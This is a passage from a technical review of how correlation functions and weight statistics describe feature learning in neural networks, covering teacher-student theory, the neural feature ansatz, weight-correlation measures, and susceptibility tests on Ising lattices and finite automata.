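Even then, Q describes the readout weights, not the hidden activations. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the effective kernel from the empirical kernel, which measures the similarity of hidden activations in a trained network. The two coincide only at infinite width. Theories of the empirical kernel in nonlinear networks generally keep the whole n × n matrix as the order parameter, rather than a single number.

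Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) develop such a theory in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*. They make the readout weights smaller, of order 1/N instead of 1/√N, which forces the hidden neurons to change substantially even at infinite width. They compare feedforward networks, whose layers have separate weights, with recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. When the training signal is weak, the theory predicts the same activation similarities in both. Above a critical strength, activations at different time steps become correlated only in the recurrent network. In their simulations of recurrent networks, the measured similarities approached the predictions as width increased. Here a correlation function does reveal a difference in internal structure, although the designer built in that difference by choosing whether to share weights.

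### Learning from a known network

So far n has been proportional to N, which means there are far fewer examples than the network's N × N₀ incoming weights. To study what happens when the two numbers are comparable, theorists train a network, the student, on data generated by a second network, the teacher, whose weights they know.

In the simplest version, teacher and student have the same architecture. The teacher's weights W⁰ are random, the inputs are Gaussian, and the labels contain some noise. The student knows the prior and the noise level but not W⁰, and its weights W are a sample from the Bayesian posterior. The overlap of neuron i with its counterpart in the teacher is

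(1/N₀) Σ_j W_ij W⁰_ij.

The overlap between two independent posterior samples W and W′ is 0 if the two sets of weights are unrelated and close to 1 if they match.

The two overlaps have the same average, a fact known as the Nishimori identity. The teacher's weights come from the prior, and the teacher generates the data. Given the data, the teacher's weights therefore follow the posterior, as the student's do, so replacing the teacher with a second student leaves every average unchanged.

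This requires the student's assumptions to be correct. Suppose the teacher has a single weight, and the student observes it once with noise of variance 1. Both overlaps are then 1/2 on average. If the student wrongly assumes a noise variance of 3, its average overlap with the teacher is 1/4, but the average overlap between two posterior samples is 1/8.

The overlap of two samples can also be expressed through correlation functions. Since the samples are independent, it equals the average of ⟨W_ij⟩² over the inputs j. In the matched case ⟨W_ij²⟩ averages 1, so one minus the overlap is the average variance of a weight, which is its connected two-point function. An overlap of zero means the weights still fluctuate as much as under the prior. The overlap is meaningful only if the posterior is restricted to a single ordering of the hidden neurons, because otherwise every neuron can exchange roles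 with every other and all the overlaps vanish.

### Which features become learnable, and when

Barbier and colleagues let N₀ and N grow in proportion, with n proportional to N₀². With little data, no student neuron resembles any particular teacher neuron, but the student still learns something about the combinations Σ_i v_i W_ij W_il, one for each pair of inputs j and l. These combinations have the same role as ⟨ab⟩ in the earlier example f(x) = abx.

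Above a critical amount of data, individual student neurons align with individual teacher neurons. Barbier and colleagues call this specialisation. Neurons with large readout weights align first because the labels depend on them more strongly.

The table gives some values for networks with half as many neurons in each hidden layer as inputs. The tanh rows come from *Statistical physics of deep learning*, and the ReLU rows come from an earlier, shorter paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025).

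| Teacher | n/N₀² | Examples per weight | What the student has learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, equal readout weights | 1 | 2 | Pair combinations only, in part |
| ReLU, Gaussian readout weights | 3 | 6 | Some individual neurons |
| tanh, readout weights of two sizes | about 5 | 10 | Neurons with the smaller readout weights begin to align |
| tanh, two hidden layers, Gaussian readout weights | about 2.8 | 3.7 | The second layer begins to align, after the first |

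The simulations behind the ReLU rows are a fairly demanding test. Barbier and colleagues used a network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and started a posterior sampler at the teacher's weights. At n/N₀² = 1, the alignment with individual neurons decayed to zero, while the overlap of the pair combinations settled at the predicted value. At n/N₀² = 3, the alignment with individual neurons persisted at the predicted level.

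The nonlinearity determines which combinations of weights the student can learn. An odd function such as tanh has no quadratic part, so the student cannot learn the pair combinations separately, and its error stays flat until neurons align. With σ(x) = x² and Gaussian weights, the output depends on the weights only through the pair combinations. Many different weight matrices produce the same combinations, so the neurons cannot be identified from any amount of data.

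For σ(x) = x², the theory's equations appear to predict aligned neurons when N is smaller than N₀, which contradicts a rigorous result. The free energy is still within about 1% of the correct value, and Barbier and colleagues cannot rule out that numerical error causes the contradiction. Their derivation uses the replica method, a technique from physics that often gives correct answers but does not prove them.

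Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate the overlap of each neuron separately, for nonlinearities without a quadratic part. The strength of neuron i relative to the noise is

a_i = (n/N₀) × v_i² / (label noise + remaining error),

where the readout weights have total squared length 1. The overlap ρ is the value that maximises

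a_i g(ρ) + ρ + log(1 − ρ).

Here g(ρ) is the average product of the activations of two neurons whose weights have overlap ρ, after removing the linear part of σ. This term favours agreement with the teacher, while the other two penalise it because few weight settings are close to the teacher's. For σ(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6, g(ρ) = ρ³. The best overlap is then zero until a_i reaches 1.46, where it jumps to about 0.645.

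Neurons cross the threshold one after another as n grows. Neurons still below the threshold act as noise for the others, so each newly learned neuron makes the next one slightly easier to learn. If the readout weights fall off like 1/i, the number of learnable neurons grows like √(n/N₀), so doubling that number takes four times as much data. The student's error falls like 1/√n until every neuron is learnable, and like 1/n after that. In this setting, a smooth power law in the total error results from many sudden changes in individual neurons.

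Simulations with 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons matched the predicted overlaps. But the sampler started with every neuron that the theory predicted to be learnable already at its teacher's weights, and the rest at random. Nguyen and Barbier acknowledge that the simulations therefore test the sizes of the overlaps but not the predicted number of learnable neurons.

The posterior can favour a solution with aligned, recognisable neurons that ordinary training would not reach in any practical time. Barbier and colleagues started both a posterior sampler and Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, from random weights. When the readout weights took only one or a few values, both got stuck at solutions without aligned neurons, and the time needed to escape grew exponentially with N₀. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian readout weights.

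### How layers transform correlations in the data

The averages above are taken over weights, whereas Fischer and colleagues fix the weights of one trained network and average over the data. They describe each class of inputs by its mean, covariance and higher cumulants, and track these through the layers.

A layer first forms weighted sums, z = Wy + b. This step multiplies the mean by W and adds b, and it turns the covariance Σ into WΣWᵀ. After the nonlinearity, the new mean depends on the variance as well as the old mean. For σ(z) = z + z²/2, the mean activation of a neuron is m + m²/2 + s/2, where m and s are the mean and variance of its weighted sum.

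In one of their tasks, both classes have mean zero, and each of the two inputs has variance 0.3 in both classes. The covariance between the inputs is 0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. A neuron that adds the two inputs therefore receives a sum with variance 1.1 in the first class and 0.1 in the second, and its mean activation is 0.55 or 0.05. The neuron turns a difference in correlation into a difference in means, which a linear output can use to distinguish the classes.

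Higher cumulants matter less inside a wide network. Each weighted sum combines many activations, and if these are only weakly dependent, its third and higher cumulants shrink as the layer gets wider. Fischer and colleagues therefore keep only means and covariances after the first layer. To see how much this loses, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST in three ways:

- Networks trained on the real images reached about 94% accuracy or more.
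- Networks trained on artificial images with the same mean and covariance for each digit scored 2.4 percentage points lower.
- A model that passes only means and covariances from layer to layer lost a further 0.9 points.

On MNIST, means and covariances already account for about 91% accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 the model with only means and covariances did slightly better than ordinary training (37.6% against 34.8%). These results qualify Batterman and Woodward's claim that image-recognition networks succeed because they pick up higher-order correlations. But both CIFAR-10 scores are far below those of convolutional networks, so the comparison suggests that fully connected networks fail to use the higher-order correlations, not that the correlations are unimportant. Fischer and colleagues also built a task in which the classes differ only from the third cumulant upwards. The model performed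 at chance until they included third-order correlations in its first layer, after which it nearly matched ordinary training.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* follows the similarity between two inputs' activations through untrained networks, taking the width to infinity before the depth. Usually this similarity approaches a fixed value exponentially fast, so deep layers lose the information that distinguishes the inputs. The exception that works in practice is a single critical choice of the weight and bias variances. For tanh neurons at this point, the mean square of the weighted sums falls like 1/(2ℓ) at layer ℓ, and that layer changes the similarity by only order 1/ℓ². These changes have a finite sum, so some of the original similarity survives at any depth.

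The main new result of *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* is that, at the critical point, the neural tangent kernel becomes proportional to the output similarity as depth increases. This kernel measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. In infinitely wide networks it stays constant during training and determines which patterns the network fits first, so at the critical point a correlation function of the untrained network predicts the order of learning. The prediction relies on a constant kernel, so it cannot describe networks whose hidden features change. Finite-width corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width, and initializing the weight matrices as orthogonal removes the largest of them.

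### From random teachers to real networks

Gaussian inputs are less of a restriction than random teachers. Barbier and colleagues repeated their experiment with shrunken MNIST images as inputs. A theory that uses only the covariance of the pixels predicted the student's error well, except when there were few examples. However, the labels still came from a random teacher rather than from the digits in the images. Each random neuron adds up many pixels, so its input is nearly Gaussian for almost any images. Labels that people care about can depend on the correlations that a Gaussian approximation removes, as in the third-order task of Fischer and colleagues.

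Real training also has no teacher to compare with. One can still measure the overlap between two posterior samples, but can no longer use the Nishimori identity to treat it as an overlap with the truth, because a real network's prior and noise model are not those that generated the data. A high overlap then means the posterior confines the weights tightly, which could reflect a mistaken assumption as well as a learned feature.

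The simulations that started at the teacher's weights sometimes stayed near them even when the theory gave unaligned solutions more total probability. Localised sampling that starts at a trained network can likewise show stable, well-defined neurons even when the full posterior gives more probability to solutions without them.

The prediction most likely to carry over to real networks is that strong features are learned first and weak ones only after much more data. Nguyen and Barbier motivate their power-law readout weights with similar laws in natural images and word frequencies, but they note that these laws do not directly measure the importance of features. They also found that Adam left about 5% of the weakest neurons unlearned even with abundant data. Checking the order of learning in a real network would require a list of its features from another source and a measure of how strongly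 each one affects the output.

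## Statistics of a single trained network's weights

Averaging over the neurons of one trained layer avoids the computation needed to sample a posterior. For a weight matrix W with one row w for each of its N neurons, the entries of WᵀW/N are the average products ⟨w_j w_l⟩ from the first section. These are second moments rather than covariances because the average row is not subtracted.

For any direction u in input space, uᵀWᵀWu is the sum of (w·u)² over the neurons' weight vectors w. If the sum is zero, no neuron responds to a change along u. The eigenvectors of WᵀW with the largest eigenvalues are the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly.

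Exchanging neurons does not change WᵀW, but rescaling them can. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's predictions unchanged, yet multiplies the neuron's contribution to WᵀW by 100. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes this freedom because the penalty is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Without weight decay, WᵀW partly reflects the starting weights.

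### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to another matrix,

G = average over the training examples of ∇f ∇fᵀ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. G is large in directions where a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. This proposal is the neural feature ansatz. Later versions allow a power of G instead of G itself.

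On four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices in the first layer was between 0.97 and 0.998. On 121 tabular data sets, the median was above 0.85, although here Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the starting weights before computing WᵀW. They also compared two networks that detect glasses, one with its first layer left random. The two fitted the training images equally well, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new images, and its WᵀW highlighted the pixels around the glasses.

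Another network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy. Its WᵀW and G both suggested that it relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eye region reduced it by 27.22%. So the second moment revealed a shortcut that accuracy alone would not have. But one can compute G for the first layer from the network's outputs, without the weights. When the ansatz holds for that layer, WᵀW describes which inputs the function depends on but adds little about how the network computes it.

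A kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between examples, can use the same matrix without any network. One fits the method, computes G, uses it to stretch the inputs along the important directions, and repeats. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.1% on 120 tabular data sets, against 83.7% without the stretching. For addition modulo 61, the method trained on half of all sums and reached 100% accuracy on the other half, so a second moment can be enough for generalisation. A variant with a different update rule also reached 100%, but with a different matrix, so the task does not determine the matrix.

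### How training produces the relation

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's input x is Wᵀ times the gradient k with respect to the weighted sums Wx. This gives

G = WᵀKW, where K is the average of kkᵀ.

If K were proportional to the identity, the ansatz would hold automatically. *Feature learning as alignment* tested whether this alone explains why the ansatz holds, using the sum of products of neighbouring inputs among the first five as the target. K was far from the identity, yet the cosine similarity of WᵀW and G was 0.93 (1 means proportional). Replacing K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors lowered the similarity to 0.53, so training had aligned W with K.

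Gradient descent produces this alignment because each example changes W by a multiple of kxᵀ, and K is built from the same vectors k. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, R the diagonal matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and P the matrix of dot products k_i·k_j between all pairs of examples. The first small change in the weights contributes a term proportional to XᵀRPRX to WᵀW and a term proportional to XᵀRP²RX to G. These terms are usually similar because they differ only by one factor of P.

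This derivation covers only the start of training, but two interventions support it. *Feature learning as alignment* first used data designed so that the extra factor of P spoils the match, and the correlation between the two contributions fell as random matrix theory predicted. It then made the first layer change quickly and the others slowly, which raised the similarity of WᵀW and G to nearly 1 even when the starting weights were large.

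Boix-Adsera and colleagues derive an exact relation for the end of training instead. With weight decay of strength c, the gradient of the total loss vanishes when cW plus the average of (∂ℓ/∂z)hᵀ is zero, where h is the layer's input and z = Wh. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/c) × average of (∂ℓ/∂h) hᵀ.

This relation generally fitted networks trained to convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the ansatz did, but it fits poorly during most of training. It holds at every stationary point of the loss, including one where a network has memorised random labels, so a good fit is not evidence of useful features.

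### Where the ansatz fails

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that in linear networks with L layers, the first layer's WᵀW equals G to the power 1/L if adjacent layers are balanced at initialization. With weight decay, this equality comes to hold during training from any initialization.

For nonlinear networks they give a counterexample with two ReLU neurons,

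f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0).

The incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity. If all four sign combinations of the inputs are equally common, G has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, because the two neurons are active together a quarter of the time. No power of G is proportional to the identity, but the cosine similarity with WᵀW is 0.89 for G and 0.97 for its square root. Two matrices can therefore have a similarity of 0.97 even when only one of them contains a relation between the inputs.

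Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight zero makes the ansatz exactly true, even though that neuron doesn't affect the network's output. Tansley and colleagues also find no clear link between G and accuracy. Adding a large constant to a perfect network's output makes its predictions wrong but leaves G unchanged.

In another counterexample to the ansatz, WᵀW is more informative than G. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with squaring neurons on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every input was (1, 1, 0, 0), where only x₁ and x₂ affect the output to first order. G therefore mainly reflected x₁ and x₂, but the largest weights belonged to x₃ and x₄, whose product has the larger coefficient. The cosine similarity of the two matrices was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the exact relation. The weights reveal a computation that the network has learned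 but rarely uses, and that is almost absent from gradients averaged over the data.

### The canonical representation hypothesis

*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a layer's activations. Under its canonical representation hypothesis, three matrices on the input side of a layer should be proportional to each other after training: WᵀW, the average outer product of the activations, and the average outer product of the loss gradients. The same should hold on the output side, with WWᵀ in place of WᵀW, giving six pairwise relations in total.

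The proposed cause is a balance between gradient noise, which spreads the activations out, and weight decay, which shrinks them. The proof assumes that activations and gradients have nearly the same length for every example, that the average matrices have stopped changing, and that the network is at a local minimum. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the last two conditions are hard to meet together because noise from small batches keeps the weights moving.

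In the last two layers of an image network, all six relations held well, with correlations that were above 0.7 early in training and higher later. The relations held less well in early layers. The theory predicts that the matrices are powers of one another when only some of the relations hold. In a six-layer transformer, the eigenvalues of the activation matrix scaled roughly as the third power of those of the gradient matrix in the first layer, as the second power in the next, and in direct proportion after that. The hypothesis covers only fully connected layers at the end of training.

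Ziyin and colleagues also object to the original ansatz because multiplying a network's outputs by an invertible matrix, and undoing the multiplication inside the loss, changes G without affecting training. Using gradients of the loss avoids this problem. The objection does not apply to networks with a single output, where the multiplication only rescales G.

If all six relations hold exactly, WᵀW is proportional to a projection. The layer then responds with equal strength to every direction in one subspace and not at all to directions orthogonal to it. The second moment therefore identifies the subspace but contains no information about which features the neurons detect within it.

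### What second moments miss

Two layers can have the same second moments even when their weights are arranged differently. In one layer with two inputs and four neurons, the incoming weight vectors are ±e₁ and ±e₂, the unit vectors along the two axes. In another layer of the same size, they are the four diagonal unit vectors, (±1, ±1)/√2. Averaged over neurons, both layers have ⟨w₁²⟩ = ⟨w₂²⟩ = 1/2 and ⟨w₁w₂⟩ = 0. But ⟨w₁²w₂²⟩ is 0 in the first layer, because each neuron has one zero weight, and 1/4 in the second, because both squared weights are always 1/2.

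The table also includes a wide layer of Gaussian neurons with the same second moment. The last column gives the network's output when the neurons are ReLUs with equal outgoing weights that sum to 4.

| Incoming weights | ⟨w₁²⟩ | ⟨w₁²w₂²⟩ | ⟨w₁⁴⟩ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the axes | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | abs(x₁) + abs(x₂) |
| Along the diagonals | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | √2 × the larger of abs(x₁) and abs(x₂) |
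| Gaussian | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.13 × the length of x |

One network adds the absolute values of its inputs, another returns the larger absolute value, and the third computes a distance. For standard Gaussian inputs, G is proportional to the identity in all three, so the ansatz holds exactly but does not distinguish the networks. A single fourth moment may not be enough either, because the diagonal and Gaussian layers both have ⟨w₁²w₂²⟩ = 1/4 and differ only in ⟨w₁⁴⟩.

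The nonlinearity determines whether the difference matters. If the neurons square their inputs, as in the squaring networks of Barbier and colleagues, the output depends only on WᵀW, so all three networks compute the same function.

### Higher-order statistics of trained weights

No published work appears to have systematically measured the joint third- or fourth-order moments of trained weights. One obstacle is that the fourth moments can far outnumber the weights they summarise. A layer of 1,024 neurons that reads 28 × 28 images has about 800,000 weights, with about 308,000 distinct second moments and 16 billion distinct fourth moments. Researchers would have to choose in advance a few combinations to measure.

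Recent calculations of fourth-order statistics concern random weights. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) calculates how the shape of the weight distribution affects signals in untrained networks. Independent weights drawn from a uniform distribution have an excess kurtosis ⟨w⁴⟩/⟨w²⟩² − 3 of −6/5, compared with zero for a Gaussian. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) considers random orthogonal matrices, whose entries have nonzero connected four-point functions before any training. PyTorch, a widely used software library, draws the initial weights of linear layers from a uniform distribution by default. A nonzero fourth cumulant measured after training may therefore be left over from initialization.

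In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested whether the second moments of a trained network's weights are enough to reproduce its accuracy. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and estimated the covariance of the weights in each layer. They then built new networks with Gaussian weights of the same covariances, rotating each layer to match the random activations of the previous one. When the networks were wide enough, the new ones classified images with accuracy comparable to the trained ones.

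Resampling destroys every higher-order connected correlation function of the weights, so these networks' accuracy seems to depend little on them. But these networks use fixed spatial filters and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. Higher-order structure may matter more where a network must also learn the filters. Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian model too restrictive for trained networks in general.

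### Predicting generalisation from weight statistics

Earlier work used weight statistics mainly to predict how well a network generalises. *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks?* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2020) defines a layer's weight correlation as the average absolute cosine similarity between the weight vectors of pairs of neurons. The paper adds this quantity to a standard upper bound on the gap between training and test loss. The resulting bound grows with the weight correlation, but its derivation assumes a Gaussian posterior in which all pairs of neurons in a layer are equally correlated.

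Across nine networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kendall's τ between weight correlation and the generalisation gap was 0.33, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The part of the bound that depends on how far the weights moved also had a τ of 0.33 with the gap, and the combination had a τ of 0.61. With nine networks, unrelated rankings give values that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.27, so 0.33 is weak evidence and 0.61 is moderate. ResNet18 and ResNet50 had similar gaps (2.68 and 2.81) despite weight correlations of 0.73 and 0.28.

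Jin and colleagues also penalised weight correlation during training, which is a better test of whether the correlation matters. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the error of a slimmed-down VGG19 network from 40.5% to 38.8%. On MNIST, it cut the weight correlation of a slimmed-down VGG16 from 0.50 to 0.31, but the error went from 1.4% to 1.6%, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

Work on the ansatz suggests why low weight correlation cannot always be good. Tansley and colleagues trained networks with 20 inputs on targets that depend on only five directions, and the first layer learned to concentrate on about five. The average absolute cosine similarity between random vectors is 0.18 in 20 dimensions and 0.375 in five. A network that correctly ignores the irrelevant directions would therefore have a higher weight correlation than an untrained one, and penalising the correlation would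 hinder the network from learning to ignore them.

Martin and Mahoney, whose work Batterman and Woodward summarise, studied the eigenvalues of WᵀW for trained weight matrices W. If W is a large square matrix of independent entries with variance 1/N, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between 0 and 4. In large trained networks, the eigenvalues instead have a heavy tail extending to much larger values. Martin and Mahoney interpret this tail as a sign that the weights have become strongly correlated, and as a form of regularisation that arises during training without an explicit penalty.

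A few very large independent weights can also produce a heavy tail, so attributing the tail to correlations requires checking that it disappears when the entries of W are shuffled. The eigenvalues also don't specify the directions of the eigenvectors. Rotating a layer's input weights at random leaves every eigenvalue unchanged but generally ruins the network. The drop from 0.93 to 0.53 in *Feature learning as alignment* came from the same kind of change, which randomised the eigenvectors of K but kept its eigenvalues.

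### Whether correlation functions explain as well as predict

Batterman and Woodward argue that correlation functions are useful for more than prediction. Classical learning theory limits the functions a network can compute but allows any data distribution, so its guarantees must cover the worst case. Batterman and Woodward think this omits the main reason networks succeed, which is that real images have special statistics that networks use.

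Batterman and Woodward draw an analogy with materials science. A block made of equal layers of two materials with thermal conductivities 1 and 100 has a conductivity of 50.5 along the layers, the arithmetic mean, and about 2 across them, the harmonic mean. The proportions of the materials are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from their arrangement relative to the heat flow. Correlation functions describe such arrangements at scales between atoms and the whole block. Batterman and Woodward suggest that networks likewise find correlations at scales between the pixel and the whole image, and that these correlations characterise classes such as dogs and cats.

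Woodward holds that a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. Correlations in data pass this test to some extent. Batterman and Woodward cite *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), which trained networks on copies of CIFAR-10 that preserve progressively more of its cumulants. The results suggest that networks use means and covariances first and higher-order correlations later. Fischer and colleagues also found a small effect, a loss of 2.4 points of accuracy, when they removed higher cumulants from MNIST.

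The claim that networks find N-point correlation functions is harder to test because, without a limit on N, it is true of any classifier. Every function of black-and-white pixels is a weighted sum of products of pixels, so its average over a class is a weighted sum of N-point functions. The claim is informative only if it specifies which correlations matter or how high N must be. The three-point plots for sevens and fours show that three-point correlations could help separate the two digits, but not that a trained network uses them.

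Evidence from the weights is also limited. Batterman and Woodward note that the covariance eigenvalues of many image collections follow similar power laws, and they connect this with the heavy tails that Martin and Mahoney found. But both spectra are second-order statistics, and Gaussian data can have the same covariance. Similar spectra also do not show that the weights copied the data. Guth and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that the main directions of a layer's input activations approximate those of its weight covariance.

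A controlled test at fourth order seems possible. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) constructs inputs whose projections look Gaussian up to fourth order except in one plane of input space. A network that learned this signal would need weights in that plane, and WᵀW, a second-order statistic, could reveal them. So detecting what a network learned from higher-order correlations in the data does not necessarily require higher-order statistics of its weights.

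A materials scientist would build a second sample with the same correlation functions and check that it behaves the same way. Guth and colleagues come closest to this method with their resampled networks. Networks whose weights were resampled with the same second moments behaved approximately like the originals, which supports explaining performance by weight correlations, at least for those networks.

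Batterman and Woodward believe we can understand why networks succeed without knowing in detail how they work inside. This may be right for generalisation, but it doesn't explain how a network represents what it has learned. The two networks from the first section both compute f(x) = x, one with a single neuron and the other with two. They can learn from the same data, so the statistics of the data cannot explain why they differ.

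## Tests on systems whose structure is known

Researchers have tested whether covariances can reveal a system's internal structure by measuring them in systems whose structure is already known. These include a magnet with walls in it, small programs with readable rules, and transformers trained on simulated physics. Most of the tests give the expected result, although some would have given it for simpler reasons than those proposed.

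### Spins divided by walls

The Ising model is a standard model of a magnet. Each site of a square grid holds a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. Configurations occur with probability proportional to exp(−β × energy), as weights do in the Gibbs posterior. At small β the spins are nearly independent. As β rises towards a critical value of about 0.441, correlations reach further until they span the grid.

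Elliott and Murfet simulated a 20 × 20 lattice and removed all but one spin from a middle column, making a wall with a one-site gap. They picked a probe spin in the left half and estimated its covariance with the total spin of each half, using 20,000 samples at each β. Multiplying each covariance by β gives the rate at which that half's total spin would change in response to a weak magnetic field at the probe.

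Below β = 0.2, both covariances are small. Near β = 0.35, the covariance with the left half is more than 25 times the covariance with the right half. Near the critical value, the ratio falls towards 1, because correlations then reach both halves.

The wall probably accounts for only part of the ratio of 25. The lattice wraps around, so its first and last columns are neighbours and the two halves touch along a full border of 20 sites. Distance alone therefore favours the left half. At β = 0.35 the correlation length of the Ising model is about 2.6 sites, so a probe in the middle of the left half would give a ratio of about 8 even without a wall. A run on an undivided lattice would isolate the effect of the wall.

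The second experiment is more convincing. Elliott and Murfet removed the outer edge of the lattice, so that nothing wraps around, and built a wall across the right half only. Region A is the whole left half, B is the upper right and C is the lower right. The wall separates B from C, but A is open to both. They placed two probes in each region and computed all the covariances at β = 0.44.

| Probe | Total spin of A | Total spin of B | Total spin of C |
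| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper probe in A | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| Lower probe in A | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| Both probes in B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| Both probes in C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

The near-zero entries between B and C show the wall. It still keeps these correlations small this close to the critical value because any correlation between B and C has to go through A, around the end of the wall.

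The upper probe covaries about as strongly with a single spin in B as with one in its own region, A, which is correct because no wall separates the two regions. Its average covariance per spin is 0.15 to 0.25 in A and 0.19 in B. The larger matrix entry for A therefore comes mostly from A's size, since A has 162 spins and B has 81. Elliott and Murfet also chose the three regions in advance, so the matrix confirms a division they already had in mind, much as a susceptibility matrix for a network uses components that the experimenter has chosen.

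For networks, choosing the temperature is the harder problem. The same wall can be obvious at one β and invisible at another, and nobody knows in advance which nβ suits a given network. Above the critical β, the simulation also gets stuck with most spins pointing one way, and the measured covariances fall sharply. The exact covariances are large there because they include both orientations. Elliott and Murfet compare this to sampling within a single basin of a network's loss.

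### Programs with the same behaviour and different rules

A Turing machine is a simple program that consists of a table of rules. Each rule gives, for the current state and the symbol it reads, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Murfet and Troiani turn this discrete table into a continuous set of weights by allowing misreadings. Let w_i be the probability of one particular misreading, and g_i(x) the number of points in the run on input x where that misreading alone would make the final answer wrong. For small w, the probability of a wrong answer on x is

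e_x(w) ≈ Σ_i w_i g_i(x).

The loss is the average of e_x² over inputs, so near the correct program

L(w) ≈ Σ_ij w_i w_j E_x[g_i(x) g_j(x)].

Each entry of the Hessian of the loss is thus twice a two-point function, averaged over inputs instead of weights. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate rules, then g_i g_j is zero whenever i and j belong to different kinds, and the Hessian splits into blocks. If two misreadings cause the same error on every input, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Murfet and Troiani prove a similar formula for all higher derivatives, in which several misreadings can happen in one run. A program that recovers from any single misreading has g_i = 0 for all i. Its error then starts at second order and its loss at fourth order, which lowers the learning coefficient.

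Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested whether susceptibilities can detect such structure in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*. The task is to accept strings of A's and B's that contain an A, and strings of 0's and 1's that contain a 0. The programs are finite automata, which read the string once from left to right and write nothing. Each has a start, an accept and a reject state, plus two intermediate states that it may use in any way.

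Snikkers and colleagues call an automaton path-separable if accepted strings pass through one set of states and rejected strings through another. Other automata accept the same strings but use the same intermediate states for both accepted and rejected strings.

The susceptibility matrix has one row per input x and one column per rule C. Snikkers and colleagues prove that in a path-separable automaton, the block with accepted inputs as rows and rules for the rejecting side as columns has rank at most 2. The same bound holds for the block with rejected inputs and rules for the accepting side. With five symbols and two states on each side, each block has ten columns, so the bound is a strong restriction.

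The reason is short. The observable for rule C is nonzero only where every other rule has its correct value. If an accepted input never uses C, then changing C alone cannot cause an error on it, so ⟨φ_C e_x²⟩ = 0. The entry −Cov[φ_C, e_x² − L] reduces to

⟨φ_C⟩⟨e_x²⟩ + Cov[φ_C, L].

The first term is a number that depends only on the rule times a number that depends only on the input, and the second term depends only on the rule. A matrix with entries of this form has rank at most 2.

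The same argument works for a neural network, with the loss on each example in place of e_x². If changing any one component in a group leaves the losses on a group of examples unchanged, the corresponding block has rank at most 2. In a real network the losses would rarely stay exactly the same, so one would have to look for blocks that are close to low rank.

Snikkers and colleagues estimated the matrices of 38,019 automata that agree with the task on a finite set of test strings. The estimated ranks obeyed the bound. The converse also held numerically in this set, where every automaton with a division of its states that gave two blocks of rank at most 2 was path-separable. With two intermediate states, there are only four divisions to try. In a two-dimensional map of the matrices, the fully path-separable automata formed one large cluster.

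Exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 leaves the task unchanged. It also leaves some automata unchanged. Others stay the same only if the two intermediate states are swapped as well, and many change in both cases. In a second theorem, Snikkers and colleagues prove that any such symmetry of an automaton appears as a permutation symmetry of its susceptibility matrix, provided that the input distribution and the prior have the same symmetry.

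All these automata give the same answers on the test strings, but the susceptibilities can distinguish them. This is the clearest evidence so far that covariances can reveal how a system computes something as well as what it computes. This evidence has two limitations. First, swapping the names of the two intermediate states generally moves an automaton to a mirrored position in the space of matrices, even though its algorithm is the same. Distances in this space therefore partly reflect arbitrary names, just as weight averages can depend on the order of the neurons.

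Second, the result does not test the link between program structure and flat directions in the loss. Neither theorem requires the loss to have a particular shape. The experiments replace e_x² with −log(1 − e_x) as the loss for sampling, and the correct program need not be a critical point of this new loss. However, an appendix constructs a small automaton in which a susceptibility detects a direction that the Hessian misses.

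### Peaks as the temperature changes

Plummer keeps the data fixed and raises the inverse temperature β from near zero, where the posterior is almost the prior. He defines the susceptibility of an observable f as β times the variance of f, which measures how much f fluctuates. Elsewhere in this field, susceptibilities measure a response to new data.

He samples three models with known redundancy:

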